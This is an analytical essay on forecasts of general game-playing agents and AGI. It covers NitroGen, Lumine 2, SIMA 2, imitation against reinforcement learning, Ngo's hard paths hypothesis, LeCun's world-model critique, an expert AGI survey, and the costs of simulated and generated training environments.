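The mixture changes from pure noise at *t* = 0 to the player's actions at *t* = 1. The model receives the frame and the mixture and learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the player's actions. During play, it starts from fresh noise and takes 16 small steps in the predicted directions. This method, called flow matching, suits games because the same frame can have several good responses, and their average may be a bad one. For example, averaging the moves left and right around a pillar would send the player into it.

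The test set has 30 tasks in ten commercial games, covering combat, navigation and game-specific mechanics. The model completed some tasks in a wide variety of games without extra training, and did about as well in randomly generated levels as in fixed ones it might have memorised. The software paused each game while the model chose its actions, so the results do not show whether it can keep up in real time.

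NitroGen's best-known result is a gain of up to 52% on unseen games. The team removed one game from the pretraining data, but then trained the model on 30 hours of recordings from that game, so it had already learned from the "unseen" game before the test. They compared it with an identical model that had the same 30 hours but no pretraining. The gain is relative, so if the model without pretraining won 40% of its fights, for example, a 52% gain would raise that to about 61%.

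The 52% gain applies only to combat in a 3D action role-playing game. In the same game, the gain was 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks built on the game's own mechanics. Averaged across different amounts of data, the gain was 25% in this game and 10% in a top-down roguelike, a game with randomly generated levels. The 5% is the most informative of these figures for a forecast about "any game", because imitation across many games taught the model what games have in common, while the difficulty of a new game comes mostly from what it doesn't share with the others.

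### From Lumine to Lumine 2

*Lumine* (2025) describes an agent built by training a pretrained vision-language model on a single game, *Genshin Impact*. The paper reports that the agent finished the game's five-hour opening storyline about as efficiently as a person. With no further training, it then completed 100 minutes of missions in *Wuthering Waves* and the five-hour first chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*. The researchers attributed this transfer to general skills such as moving through 3D spaces and using menus. The choice of games probably helped, because *Wuthering Waves* plays much like *Genshin Impact* and *Honkai: Star Rail* comes from the same developer.

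Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, that paper's first author, also led the team behind Lumine 2. The new agent builds on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba with about nine billion parameters. Faisal's *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (2026) reports that the team trained it on 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026), a Japanese summary of the model's documentation, explains how it plays. Lumine 2 receives a task, a prompt written for the particular game, and five screenshots a second. It outputs one keyboard or mouse action every 200 milliseconds and writes out its reasoning only when needed. Each step takes 136 milliseconds on average on a consumer graphics card that is also running the game, so the game never has to pause.

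This speed makes memory difficult. An agent that kept every screenshot would soon have too much to process within 200 milliseconds. Lumine 2 therefore has two kinds of memory:

- **Recent history** holds the last 24 seconds of play, or up to 120 screenshots.
- **Episodic history** holds up to 15 earlier passages of the agent's own reasoning, which together cover several minutes.

However long the session lasts, a custom method keeps both in the model's context, which is the material it can use when choosing an action. If the agent reads a door code and mentions it in its reasoning, the code can stay available for several minutes. After that, the code is lost unless the agent has repeated it or the game shows it again.

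With this short memory, Lumine 2 finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours, choosing over 400,000 actions in a row. Faisal compares this with about 27.3 hours for an average player. The agent also finished *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23 hours and took a new *World of Warcraft* character to level 31 in 21 hours. It could probably do this with so little memory because such games list the current objective and mark the next destination, so an agent can make a lot of progress by repeatedly following the latest instruction. If so, finishing a 24-hour story is weaker evidence of long-term planning than it appears.

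The weaknesses Zou reports in memory and in-context learning now limit the agent more than its low-level control (moving, aiming and clicking) does. A year earlier, the SIMA Team listed both precise control and short memory as unsolved problems. If Zou is right, the field has made much more progress on control than on memory. This supports the view that a modest amount of gameplay can teach a pretrained model to act.

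The evidence still has gaps. Lumine 2 made hours of progress in each of 35 games, 14 of them absent from its training data, but hours of progress may not be comparable across games. Kaneko (2026), in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も*, reports that performance depends on the game and that the agent can be quite clumsy. Faisal notes that the published material doesn't give the success rate for each game or the number of retries. Without those figures, readers can't tell how often the agent would finish a game that it has completed once.

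Other groups are taking the same approach. TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse* (2026) reported in October that researchers from the developer of *Genshin Impact*, with university partners, had released a family of game-playing models.

### How much of the training used reward

Many of the older forecasts concerned agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it matters how these three systems learned.

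| System | Starting point | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | Gemini Flash-Lite | First stage, mostly on recorded human play | Second stage, on tasks mostly suggested by people; later practice in new worlds |
| NitroGen | Image encoder, no language model | All of the training, on 40,000 hours of video | None |
| Lumine 2 | Qwen3.5-9B | Over 10,000 hours of gameplay | None mentioned in the abstract |

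Only SIMA 2 clearly used reward, and the SIMA Team's main comparisons with people and with SIMA 1 cover only the finished agent, so they don't show how much of its skill came from each stage of training. Lumine 2 may also have had a stage of reinforcement learning that its abstract doesn't mention. But the first Lumine learned offline, from a fixed set of data, and the simplest reading is that its successor also learned mainly by imitation.

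A forecaster who predicted that reinforcement learning would produce an agent able to finish big commercial games by the mid-2020s would have been roughly right about the date but mostly wrong about the method. The error about method should reduce confidence in the forecaster's next date, because the reasoning behind the first one did not match what happened.

### Whether imitation limits an agent

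The two methods define a good action differently. Let *π*(*a* | *o*) be the probability that an agent takes action *a* after observing *o*. Imitation learning adjusts the agent to maximise

Σ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ)

over the observations and actions in human recordings. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise the expected total reward, E[Σ *r*ₜ], over games that the agent plays itself. In the first case, an action is good if a person took it in that situation. In the second, it is good if it leads to reward, even if no person would have thought of it.

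Advocates of reinforcement learning argue that copying people caps an agent's skill near the human level. Their best example is still AlphaGo Zero, which improved without human games. The argument is sound, but it is a weak objection to these forecasts, because most require an agent to play only about as well as an ordinary person. Lumine 2's time in *Cyberpunk 2077* suggests that an agent trained largely on gameplay recordings can match an ordinary player's pace, at least in a game it has trained on.

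Agents trained by imitation can also struggle to recover from mistakes. Competent players seldom get stuck in corners, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out. An imitator that makes a small error can end up in a situation it has never seen, where it is more likely to make another. An agent that learns from its own play can learn to recover from the mistakes it makes. The problem is less serious in commercial games, because a player who dies can usually try again from a recent save. It should matter more in games where errors have permanent consequences.

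The most serious objection is that nobody has recordings of a game that has just come out. An agent that learns by imitation can rely only on what the new game shares with older ones, and NitroGen's 5% gain on game-specific tasks suggests that this may not be much. To improve further, the agent has to try things and learn which ones work, which requires some form of reward. Supporters of the pretrained route largely accept this. *Lumine* proposes online reinforcement learning as a next step beyond learning from fixed data, *NitroGen* suggests adding it after pretraining, and the SIMA Team has already used it.

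But pretrained models can now supply the reward for reinforcement learning. When SIMA 2 practiced in *ASKA*, one Gemini model invented the tasks and another judged the attempts from video, so nobody had to write a scoring rule for each task. This removes one of the main obstacles to reinforcement learning in arbitrary games, though the agent's learning is now limited by how accurately the second model can assess the video. The SIMA Team connects the method to Clune's proposal for AI that generates its own training. Researchers have started to combine pretraining with practice, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about which will contribute more.

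### Learning something new while playing

An agent that improves itself this way still adapts to an unfamiliar game more slowly than people do. In the SIMA Team's comparison, human beginners adapted within two or three tasks, while SIMA 2 needed repeated rounds of practice and retraining. To match them, an agent would need in-context learning, which is one of Lumine 2's weak points.

Other systems have this ability under easier conditions. AdA has it within XLand's family of worlds, and GPT-6 Astra has it in the turn-based puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a pretrained model can learn new rules within a session when it has time to reason and can keep its earlier reasoning. The remaining problem for this route may therefore be speed, since a model that reasons at length can't also respond five times a second.

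The SIMA Team has tried one way around this. It paired SIMA 2, which handled the controls, with the larger Gemini Pro, which planned and gave instructions. Gemini Pro reviewed the recent video at intervals and wrote a summary for its own next review, so the pair could retain information for longer than SIMA 2's memory allowed. Together they followed a diagram to build a campfire. The task was very modest, but the large model can be replaced with a better one without retraining the small one. If such pairs can play whole games, the date of a general game-playing agent will depend mainly on how soon large models can learn new games from a running summary. If they fail because games require new knowledge and fast reactions at the same moment, the small, fast models will have to learn during play, and forecasts based on the progress of large models will be too early.

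## The view that general agents will take longer

Forecasters who expect later dates mostly accept the results described so far but doubt that these results show general ability. They argue that an agent may become good at many tasks and still fail at a new one that requires something its training never rewarded. Most of these forecasters are forecasting AGI or household robots, so some of their reasons do not apply to an agent that only has to play games.

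### The hard paths hypothesis

Many forecasts of AGI are based on growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020) that a shortage of suitable training environments could also slow progress.

Ngo asks two things about any environment: whether a general agent would do much better in it than a specialist, and whether training would ever arrive at the general agent. The answer to the second depends on how training works. A network's parameters θ determine its loss *L*(θ), a measure of its errors, and training repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

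θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ).

The gradient ∇*L* points where the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step increases the loss, even if the loss is much lower elsewhere. A narrow trick can be such a minimum, so training might never find general intelligence even if it were the best possible solution to an environment.

What Ngo calls the easy paths hypothesis is that many environments give training a favourable route to general intelligence. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among complex ones that combine many tasks. If so, designers would need to discover which features keep an agent from learning only narrow skills. Competition among many agents and realistic simulation might help, but Ngo thinks nobody yet knows which features make a big difference.

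Ngo's main reason for taking hard paths seriously is that training can only score an agent on particular tasks. Nobody has a principled way to reward solutions that would also work on very different, unseen tasks. Adding tasks helps, but researchers can't cover everything they would want an AGI to do. They can also use regularisation, techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data. Ngo expects this to help, but notes that nobody knows much about whether it produces the breadth that lets people do mathematics, which they didn't evolve to do.

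One objection is that humans became generally intelligent without anyone designing their environment. Ngo replies that intelligent observers will always find that their own environment was good enough, however rare such environments are. Human evolution therefore proves that a suitable environment can exist, but is little evidence of how common such environments are. General intelligence may have required large social groups, cooked meat, long childhoods and dexterous fingers all at once.

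Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which another species has as many neurons as humans, without the extra weight or energy use, and its brain then evolves for a hundred million years while its body stays the same. He expected that most species would gain useful narrow abilities but never reach advanced mathematics, perhaps because they live alone or can't handle complex tools. Nobody can run this experiment, so it mostly shows what the hypothesis would imply. Ngo remained "very uncertain" and gave no date, concluding only that people should expect AGI later than they otherwise would.

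### Chess, Go and StarCraft

The history of game-playing programs is better evidence for this view. Researchers repeatedly chose games that seemed to require general intelligence, and found that specialised skill was enough. Programs mastered chess, Go and *StarCraft* but could do little else. In Ngo's view, neural networks are very good at learning exactly what they are rewarded for, and each of these games rewards only skill at that game.

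XLand, which DeepMind presented a year after Ngo's post, is a harder test because its designers set out to prevent specialisation. Its agents learned habits that worked across many games, so a varied environment can reward generality. But without task selection and the do-and-undo reward, the first generation learned nothing useful. General skills would have been just as useful in those worlds, but the agents no longer learned them, as the hard paths hypothesis predicts. The result is also encouraging for those who expect general agents sooner, because the researchers found ways to make the path easier.

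### What language models did to the argument

Commenters on Ngo's post raised some of the best objections. One pointed out that the lack of a good simulator was never what stopped anyone from solving Go. Agents in 2020 still struggled with the existing Atari games, so hundreds more would have helped little. OpenAI's Universe had plenty of tasks and failed anyway. Ngo accepted that the case for environments being a bottleneck at that time was much weaker, and said he was mainly thinking of the coming decades. He asked readers to imagine that the field suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If researchers would not know what to train on to get much closer to AGI, he argued, environments would eventually become the bottleneck.

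Another commenter thought the network's architecture mattered more. Evolution had to produce speakers and listeners together before language was useful, whereas an AI can start from text that people have already written. The commenter thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had the wrong architecture and that a model with a better one might become an AGI by training on the same text. Ngo replied that GPT-3 wrote well while arguably being unable to reason. He thought this suggested that predicting text does not require reasoning, and he considered it weaker evidence of the same kind as AlphaGo's narrow success. He found it plausible that progress from training on language alone would level off before reasoning appeared. But he conceded that GPT-3 had made him think the choice of environment mattered less than he had believed.

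Evidence from the six years since then has mostly supported that concession. Models first trained to predict text can now work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games within a session, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3. Environments that teach general skills may be rare, and human writing may be one of them. The hypothesis could then be true and still imply little delay, because nobody had to build that environment.

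But this took more than text prediction. Developers also train language models with feedback on their answers, and can check a program or a proof automatically. Where such feedback is missing, the models' abilities are narrow again. Ordinary Gemini models failed at most of the SIMA Team's game tasks, despite all they had learned about games from text and images. Ngo was probably too pessimistic about text, but he was right that broad knowledge doesn't automatically make a model good at tasks it wasn't rewarded for in training.

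### Convincing worlds and correct worlds

If good environments are scarce, a neural network might generate more. One commenter on Ngo's post suggested in 2020 that an agent could practise inside a text adventure run by a GPT-3-like model, or later inside a model that predicted video. Google DeepMind's Genie models have made the second idea practical. Google now calls unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* expressed scepticism about that claim.

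Critics of this approach object that a generated world can look right but get cause and effect wrong. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, use the term "visual conflation" for the mistake of assuming that a model understands physics because its video looks realistic. They find that modern models predict pixels very well but often break physical constraints, and fail when someone intervenes in the scene.

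Such errors harm an agent's training more than poor graphics do. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes a photorealistic drive in which the car ignores the steering command. This is "worse than useless" because it teaches the agent something false about its own actions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) predicts that agents will also exploit such flaws. If a box passes through a wall when pushed at a certain angle, an agent rewarded for moving boxes may learn to push at that angle. That skill would not work in an accurate environment.

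Researchers can test for this. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) recommends generating two versions of a scene with the same actions but one physical difference, such as the mass of an object, and checking whether the outcomes differ as they should. The What-If World benchmark contains 319 such pairs. *Latent State Design* proposes training agents only in generated worlds, then measuring their performance in real or highly accurate ones. According to that paper, the critics' distinction between looking right and being useful would no longer hold if a visually impressive generator with no explicit model of how the world changes trained agents as well as a system that had one, using the same computing power.

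The evidence from games is more favourable to learned worlds than this criticism suggests. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese overview of the field, describes Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, which learned a model of *Minecraft* from recordings of people playing, then improved by trial and error inside that model. It worked out how to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a new, randomly generated world each time. So an imperfect learned model was accurate enough for training on a long task. Dreamer 4 has an explicit model of how the game changes, so this isn't the refuting result.

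The SIMA Team also reports that SIMA 2, which learned in video games, can act in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3. But because those worlds are generated, the result can't show whether the same skill would work on a real street.

### LeCun's case for a different kind of model

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, rejects both large language models and video generators as routes to human-level intelligence. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he explains why a method that works for text fails for video. A language model can't know the next word, but it can give a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary, and nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame. In a September 2026 keynote, transcribed in Chinese in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he gives the example of a camera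 filming the corner of a room. The next frame may depend on whether someone walks in, which can't be determined from the current frame.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of what comes next. In its simplest form, an encoder *E* turns an observation *x*ₜ into a representation *s*ₜ = *E*(*x*ₜ). A predictor *P* then estimates the next representation from the current one and an action *a*ₜ:

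*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Training reduces the gap between *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ and *E*(*x*ₜ₊₁), so the model can leave out what it cannot predict. LeCun compares this to using the gas law to predict pressure from temperature and volume without tracking molecules. The main difficulty is collapse, in which the encoder produces the same output for every input, making prediction trivial.

An agent with such a model could plan by searching for a sequence of actions that should lead to its goal. LeCun says that a pure language model can't do this, and so needs training for every situation it may meet. He accepts that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, but considers this a very primitive kind of search. 蒋 describes a result that illustrates LeCun's concern. A language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis could give plausible routes, but did badly when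 it had to take a detour, because it had learned what directions look like without learning a usable map.

His favourite evidence comes from the physical world. According to the 雷峰网 transcript, a 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of recordings still haven't built a car that can drive itself everywhere. No robot can clear a table and load a dishwasher the first time someone asks, as a ten-year-old can.

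LeCun also compares quantities of data. The public text used to train a large language model comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. A child's optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for half of their life has received about as much through vision:

2 × 10⁶ × 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

This shows that text is a small part of the information available to people, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. LeCun himself says that much of what a camera records is unpredictable detail that an intelligent system should ignore.

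LeCun has a financial interest in being right. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup built around this approach. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that the company had raised $1.03 billion and had no product as of June. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view in April that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. This puts human-level AI after April 2031, but the forecast is hard to score because it gives no median or latest date.

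In the September keynote, LeCun proposed judging intelligence by how quickly a system learns a new task and how many kinds of task it can learn quickly. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is impressive by the first standard but much less so by the second, because all the games were turn-based puzzles. Still, GPT-6 Astra is the kind of model LeCun calls a dead end, and it learned new virtual tasks about as efficiently as people do.

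### A forecast for every desk job

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides much later dates, for a much more demanding milestone. Its panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by performance in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
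- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave a year, assuming that this happened. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

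These years are conditional, so the overall chance of AGI by each one is lower. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not sometime between those years.

The question also asks when panelists will agree, which could be after the system appears. The blogger titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, made a similar criticism of an earlier question from the same panel, arguing that it mixed beliefs about AI progress with beliefs about what the panel would say, and that respondents had probably misread it. The institute changed how it described that result but maintained that the main findings stood. In the 2026 survey, the effect is probably small compared with the 26 years between the quartiles.

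There is some evidence that the panel underestimated how quickly AI's software skills would advance in the near term. The median expert forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by the same measure. However, the panel's date for AGI depends on much more than software.

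Much of the difference between this forecast and one about games comes from the word "every". The date depends on when the last occupation meets the standard, even if the typical one meets it much earlier. If each of 100 occupations independently had a 99% chance of meeting it by a certain year, the chance that all of them would meet it by then would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. Real occupations are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but a few difficult ones can still add decades. A standard based on randomly selected games is easier to meet because an agent can fail at some unusual games and still pass.

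Game forecasts also often use an ordinary player as the human standard, whereas this milestone requires the system to beat most professionals at work they have done for years. Games give quick feedback and let players start again, while the results of a legal strategy or a management decision may take years to appear. Finally, a laboratory can demonstrate a game-playing agent regardless of cost, but the milestone requires a product cheap enough to sell.

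A forecaster can therefore expect a general game-playing agent by 2030 and this form of AGI in 2050 without contradiction. AI researchers have given much earlier dates for individual games than for the automation of all work. This AGI milestone excludes physical tasks, so neither slow progress in robotics nor LeCun's examples of driving and loading a dishwasher can explain its late date.

### Which arguments apply inside virtual worlds

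If simulated worlds misrepresent reality, that would mainly delay robots and other agents that have to work outside them. An agent that trains in a game, or on recordings of it, learns the rules it will be tested on, even if those rules let objects float. The problem returns only if developers replace real games with learned imitations to get more variety. Mistakes in those imitations could slow the reinforcement learning route, but would not affect an agent like Lumine 2 that learns from recordings of real games.

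Part of Ngo's argument also applies only outside games. He expected flexible tool use to be very hard to simulate, and noted that even the best video games were far from supporting it. That makes games a poor place to develop AGI, but an agent that only plays games will never need interactions that no game supports. His central claim does apply to agents meant to learn any game as fast as a person, because a new game may reward a skill that no earlier game required. The claim matters less for typical commercial games, which reuse many of the same controls, maps and quests.

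Researchers quoted by 蒋 identify gaps that would hold agents back inside games as well. Danijar Hafner, who led Dreamer 4, says that agents need temporal abstraction, the ability to predict how a situation will develop without simulating every moment. A player needs this to judge whether a new city will be useful hours later, and Lumine 2's trouble with memory suggests a related weakness. Josh Tenenbaum of MIT notes that people also model one another's minds. The XLand agent that never learned to lead its co-player had a simple version of this problem. Tenenbaum doubts that larger world models alone will reproduce human thinking.

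Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasises metacognition, a system's knowledge of what it does and does not know. A player who realises that they have misunderstood a rule can stop and experiment, while an agent without this ability may repeat the same mistake for hours. These are better reasons to expect general game-playing agents to arrive late than arguments about driving or desk jobs, because even a perfect simulator would not remove them. Hafner is nevertheless optimistic, and thinks a system that could represent the rules by which the world works would already be very close to AGI.

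## Whether virtual environments are cheaper to learn in

An agent that needs centuries of practice is a realistic prospect only if someone can pay for those centuries, so the case for reinforcement learning in virtual worlds depends on cheap experience. People who call virtual practice cheap usually mean that the world costs little to run. That is only one of four costs, and often the smallest. A rough formula for the whole bill is

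*C* = *B* + *kq* + *n*(*w* + *a*).

Building the world costs *B*. The designers write *k* tasks at a cost of *q* each, including a grader, the program or model that scores the agent's attempts. The agent then takes *n* steps, and each step costs *w* for running the world and *a* for running and training the agent. Moving from a physical robot to a simulator greatly reduces *w* and leaves *a* unchanged, but it adds *B* because the simulated world has to be built.

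### Centuries of practice in a few weeks

Each of DeepMind's final XLand agents trained for 200 billion steps. At an assumed 15 steps a second, a common rate for game-playing agents, that comes to

200 × 10⁹ ÷ 15 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 420 years.

The true rate in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* was 7.5 steps a second, which doubles the total to about 845 years. Converting steps into years therefore requires checking the rate first.

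A simulator shortens the calendar time needed for training because it can run faster than real time and a computer can run many copies at once, all training the same agent. If *m* copies each run at *s* times normal speed, the calendar time is the total experience divided by *m* × *s*. A thousand copies at six times normal speed would get through 845 years of experience in about seven weeks.

A robotics laboratory can add robots but can't speed them up, because a dropped cup takes just as long to fall however fast the computer is. Matching DeepMind's rate of about 50,000 steps a second would take about 6,700 robots working day and night. At an assumed $10,000 each, the robots alone would cost $67 million. The laboratory would also have to pay for repairs and for people to put the objects back after every attempt, which a simulator does instantly.

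Commercial games fall between the two. They are easy to copy, but most run at the speed people play, and each copy needs its own share of a graphics card. A lab would need thousands of machines to collect 845 years of play in *Cyberpunk 2077* in seven weeks. This is a serious problem for an agent that learns from scratch, but a small one for an agent that starts from a pretrained model. A hundred machines would need just over four days to produce the 10,000 hours of play that Lumine 2 learned from.

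### Kinetix

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) shows how few resources a simulated world can need. It generates tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. These parts can make a walking figure, a pinball table or a lunar lander. The agent controls every motor and thruster in the scene, and its goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching anything red. It receives a reward of 1 for success and −1 for touching red, plus a small reward for moving closer.

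Most of the Kinetix engine's speed comes from running the same instructions for every scene, a restriction that lets one graphics chip simulate thousands of different levels at once. Many other simulators run different instructions for different kinds of body, which makes it hard for a chip to process the bodies together. The Kinetix agent also trains on the same chip that runs the simulation, which avoids moving data back and forth.

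The engine alone reached about 9 million steps a second on a single Nvidia L40S GPU with 16,384 copies running. That is 4.5 times the best speed of Box2D, the conventional engine whose design it follows. Box2D was faster with fewer than 1,024 copies.

At its top speed, the engine could simulate a billion steps in less than two minutes. Training the general agent for a billion steps took nine hours on medium-sized levels and fourteen on large ones. Some of the gap arises because training used fewer copies and spent time trying out levels, but physics clearly took up only a small part of the training time. Once *w* is this low, speeding up the world further saves very little, because *a* makes up almost all of the total.

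Cheap steps are also not always useful steps. Most randomly generated levels are either trivial or impossible. The generator throws out levels that solve themselves when the agent does nothing, but it has no practical way to recognise the impossible ones. The training system therefore plays each candidate level many times and scores it by

*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the agent's success rate. The score is zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds, and highest when it succeeds half the time. The agent then trains on the levels with the highest scores.

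Matthews and colleagues tested their agents on 74 hand-designed levels that were not used in training. After 5 billion steps, the agent could solve most of the small levels and some of the medium ones on first encounter. On the large levels, it improved slowly and unevenly. An agent trained on random large levels without the selection step did worse than one that pressed buttons at random. The researchers suspect that more of the large levels are impossible, which leaves less for the agent to learn from. An impossible level costs as much to run as a useful one, so the price of a step hardly reflects how much the agent can learn from it.

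Broad practice made some later learning take much less training. In one level, a car has to drive away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent that trained only on this level never reached the goal in a billion steps. The general agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded about 5% of the time, and a little extra training made it reliable. But Matthews and colleagues saw broad practice turn failure into success like this on only 2 of the 74 levels, and on another level it slowed the agent's learning.

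Kinetix also gives its agent the exact position, speed and mass of every object. A commercial game provides only a picture, and an agent needs a larger network and more compute to interpret it.

### When the agent costs more than the world

The Kinetix agent is a tiny network. If a large language model replaced it, running the agent would account for nearly all of the cost. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists Gemini 4 Carbon, the company's most capable reasoning model, at $20 per million output tokens. If the model wrote 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) before each action, each action would cost 0.4 cents, excluding the charge for reading the screen, and a billion actions would cost $4 million. Kinetix needed nine hours for a billion steps, which would cost $18 at an assumed $2 an hour for the chip.

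Google's own costs are lower than its list prices, and the large model may need far fewer steps. On these figures, the large model is still cheaper for any task it can learn in under 4,500 actions. The pretrained approach therefore doesn't need cheap experience as XLand did. Each step costs much more, but the approach relies on pretraining to keep the number of steps small.

This comparison also explains why small game-playing models such as Lumine 2 are appealing. They keep *a* low, but this limits them to a short memory.

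### Worlds generated on demand

Learned world models could reduce the work of building a virtual world, because the model generates it from a user's one-sentence description. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, predicts each new frame from earlier frames and the agent's latest action. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reported that Genie 3 could sustain a world for several minutes and keep up to a minute of its own output in memory, so a player could turn back and find a place unchanged. Its predecessor could sustain a world for 20 seconds and did not respond in real time.

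The Decoder noted that Genie 3 allowed agents only a restricted set of actions and could not reliably simulate several agents together. The first public version, Google's *Project Genie*, was even more limited. It capped each world at 60 seconds, and Google warned that scenes might break the laws of physics and that controls might lag. Google extended the limit to three minutes in November 2026.

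Google opened Genie 4 to developers on 19 November (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). The model produces interactive worlds at 720p with sound, and users can change the weather or add characters by typing. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists the model's remaining weaknesses: a session supports around a minute of continuous interaction, objects can change or drift as it continues, and complex interactions between several agents remain a research problem.

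A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), says that Genie 4 generates frames from a moving window of recent ones without building a lasting 3D model of the place, and that users can't return to a session that has ended. In an ordinary game, a developer can save a difficult moment and let the agent retry it many times, as the SIMA Team did with its saved game states, but Genie 4 has no equivalent.

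The picture takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press. Lumine 2 acts every 0.2 seconds, so it would often choose another action before seeing the effect of the last one. A minute is long enough for one of AdA's attempts at a task, which lasted 10 to 40 seconds, but far too short to learn to manage a village or finish a story.

The price is the biggest obstacle to using Genie 4 in bulk. 凤凰网 puts it at about $6.05 a minute:

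- 10,000 hours of practice, about what Lumine 2 had, would cost $3.6 million.
- 845 years, the experience of an XLand agent, would cost $2.7 billion. The highest standard tier allows ten sessions at once, so the practice would also take more than 80 years.

Google can train its own agents at cost and without these quotas, and prices for AI services tend to fall. Still, an agent usually costs more to run than its environment, and with Genie 4 the reverse is true. The language model in the earlier example, acting once a second, would cost 24 cents a minute, while the generated world would cost about 25 times as much. For now, generating a variety of worlds is cheap, but having agents practise in them is expensive.

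Worlds generated by models such as Genie 3 need a separate system to grade the agent's attempts. TechRepublic quotes Google's statement that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions. When SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3, a Gemini model had to judge each attempt, which added the cost of running another model.

### Twenty-five developers for ten years

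Hand-built worlds may be affordable too. In an online forum, one participant suspected that simulating an environment as complex as the one that shaped human intelligence would be very difficult. Another replied that *Minecraft* put an upper limit on the cost of a rich world, since about 25 developers worked on it for ten years and one person made its core features in two years of spare time. The second participant thought a small, competent team with $10 million to $100 million could build a sufficiently complex world, perhaps including special chips to run it fast enough.

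Employing twenty-five people for ten years at an assumed $200,000 each per year would cost $50 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. The argument is convincing about complexity but weaker about learning, because a complicated world can still reward only narrow tricks, as in Ngo's hard paths hypothesis. *Minecraft* also leaves most goals to its players, so to train an agent there by reward, somebody has to decide what counts as success and write a way to detect it for thousands of tasks.

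### The market for environments

AI companies now buy such tasks in large numbers, mostly to teach language models to write code and use office software. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build environments, for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. In a typical product, the agent works in a copy of Excel and must turn raw data into a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a correct table.

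More elaborate products simulate a whole office, including its documents. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes a copy of Google Workspace containing the files of a legal case. The agent has to compare the maximum liability of two oil companies, and a grader marks its answer against a list of criteria. AI models help write the documents, which keeps the cost down.

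The prices that Barber and Denain collected vary widely:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex software engineering task | Up to $20,000, rarely |
| Contract with a lab | Often six to seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

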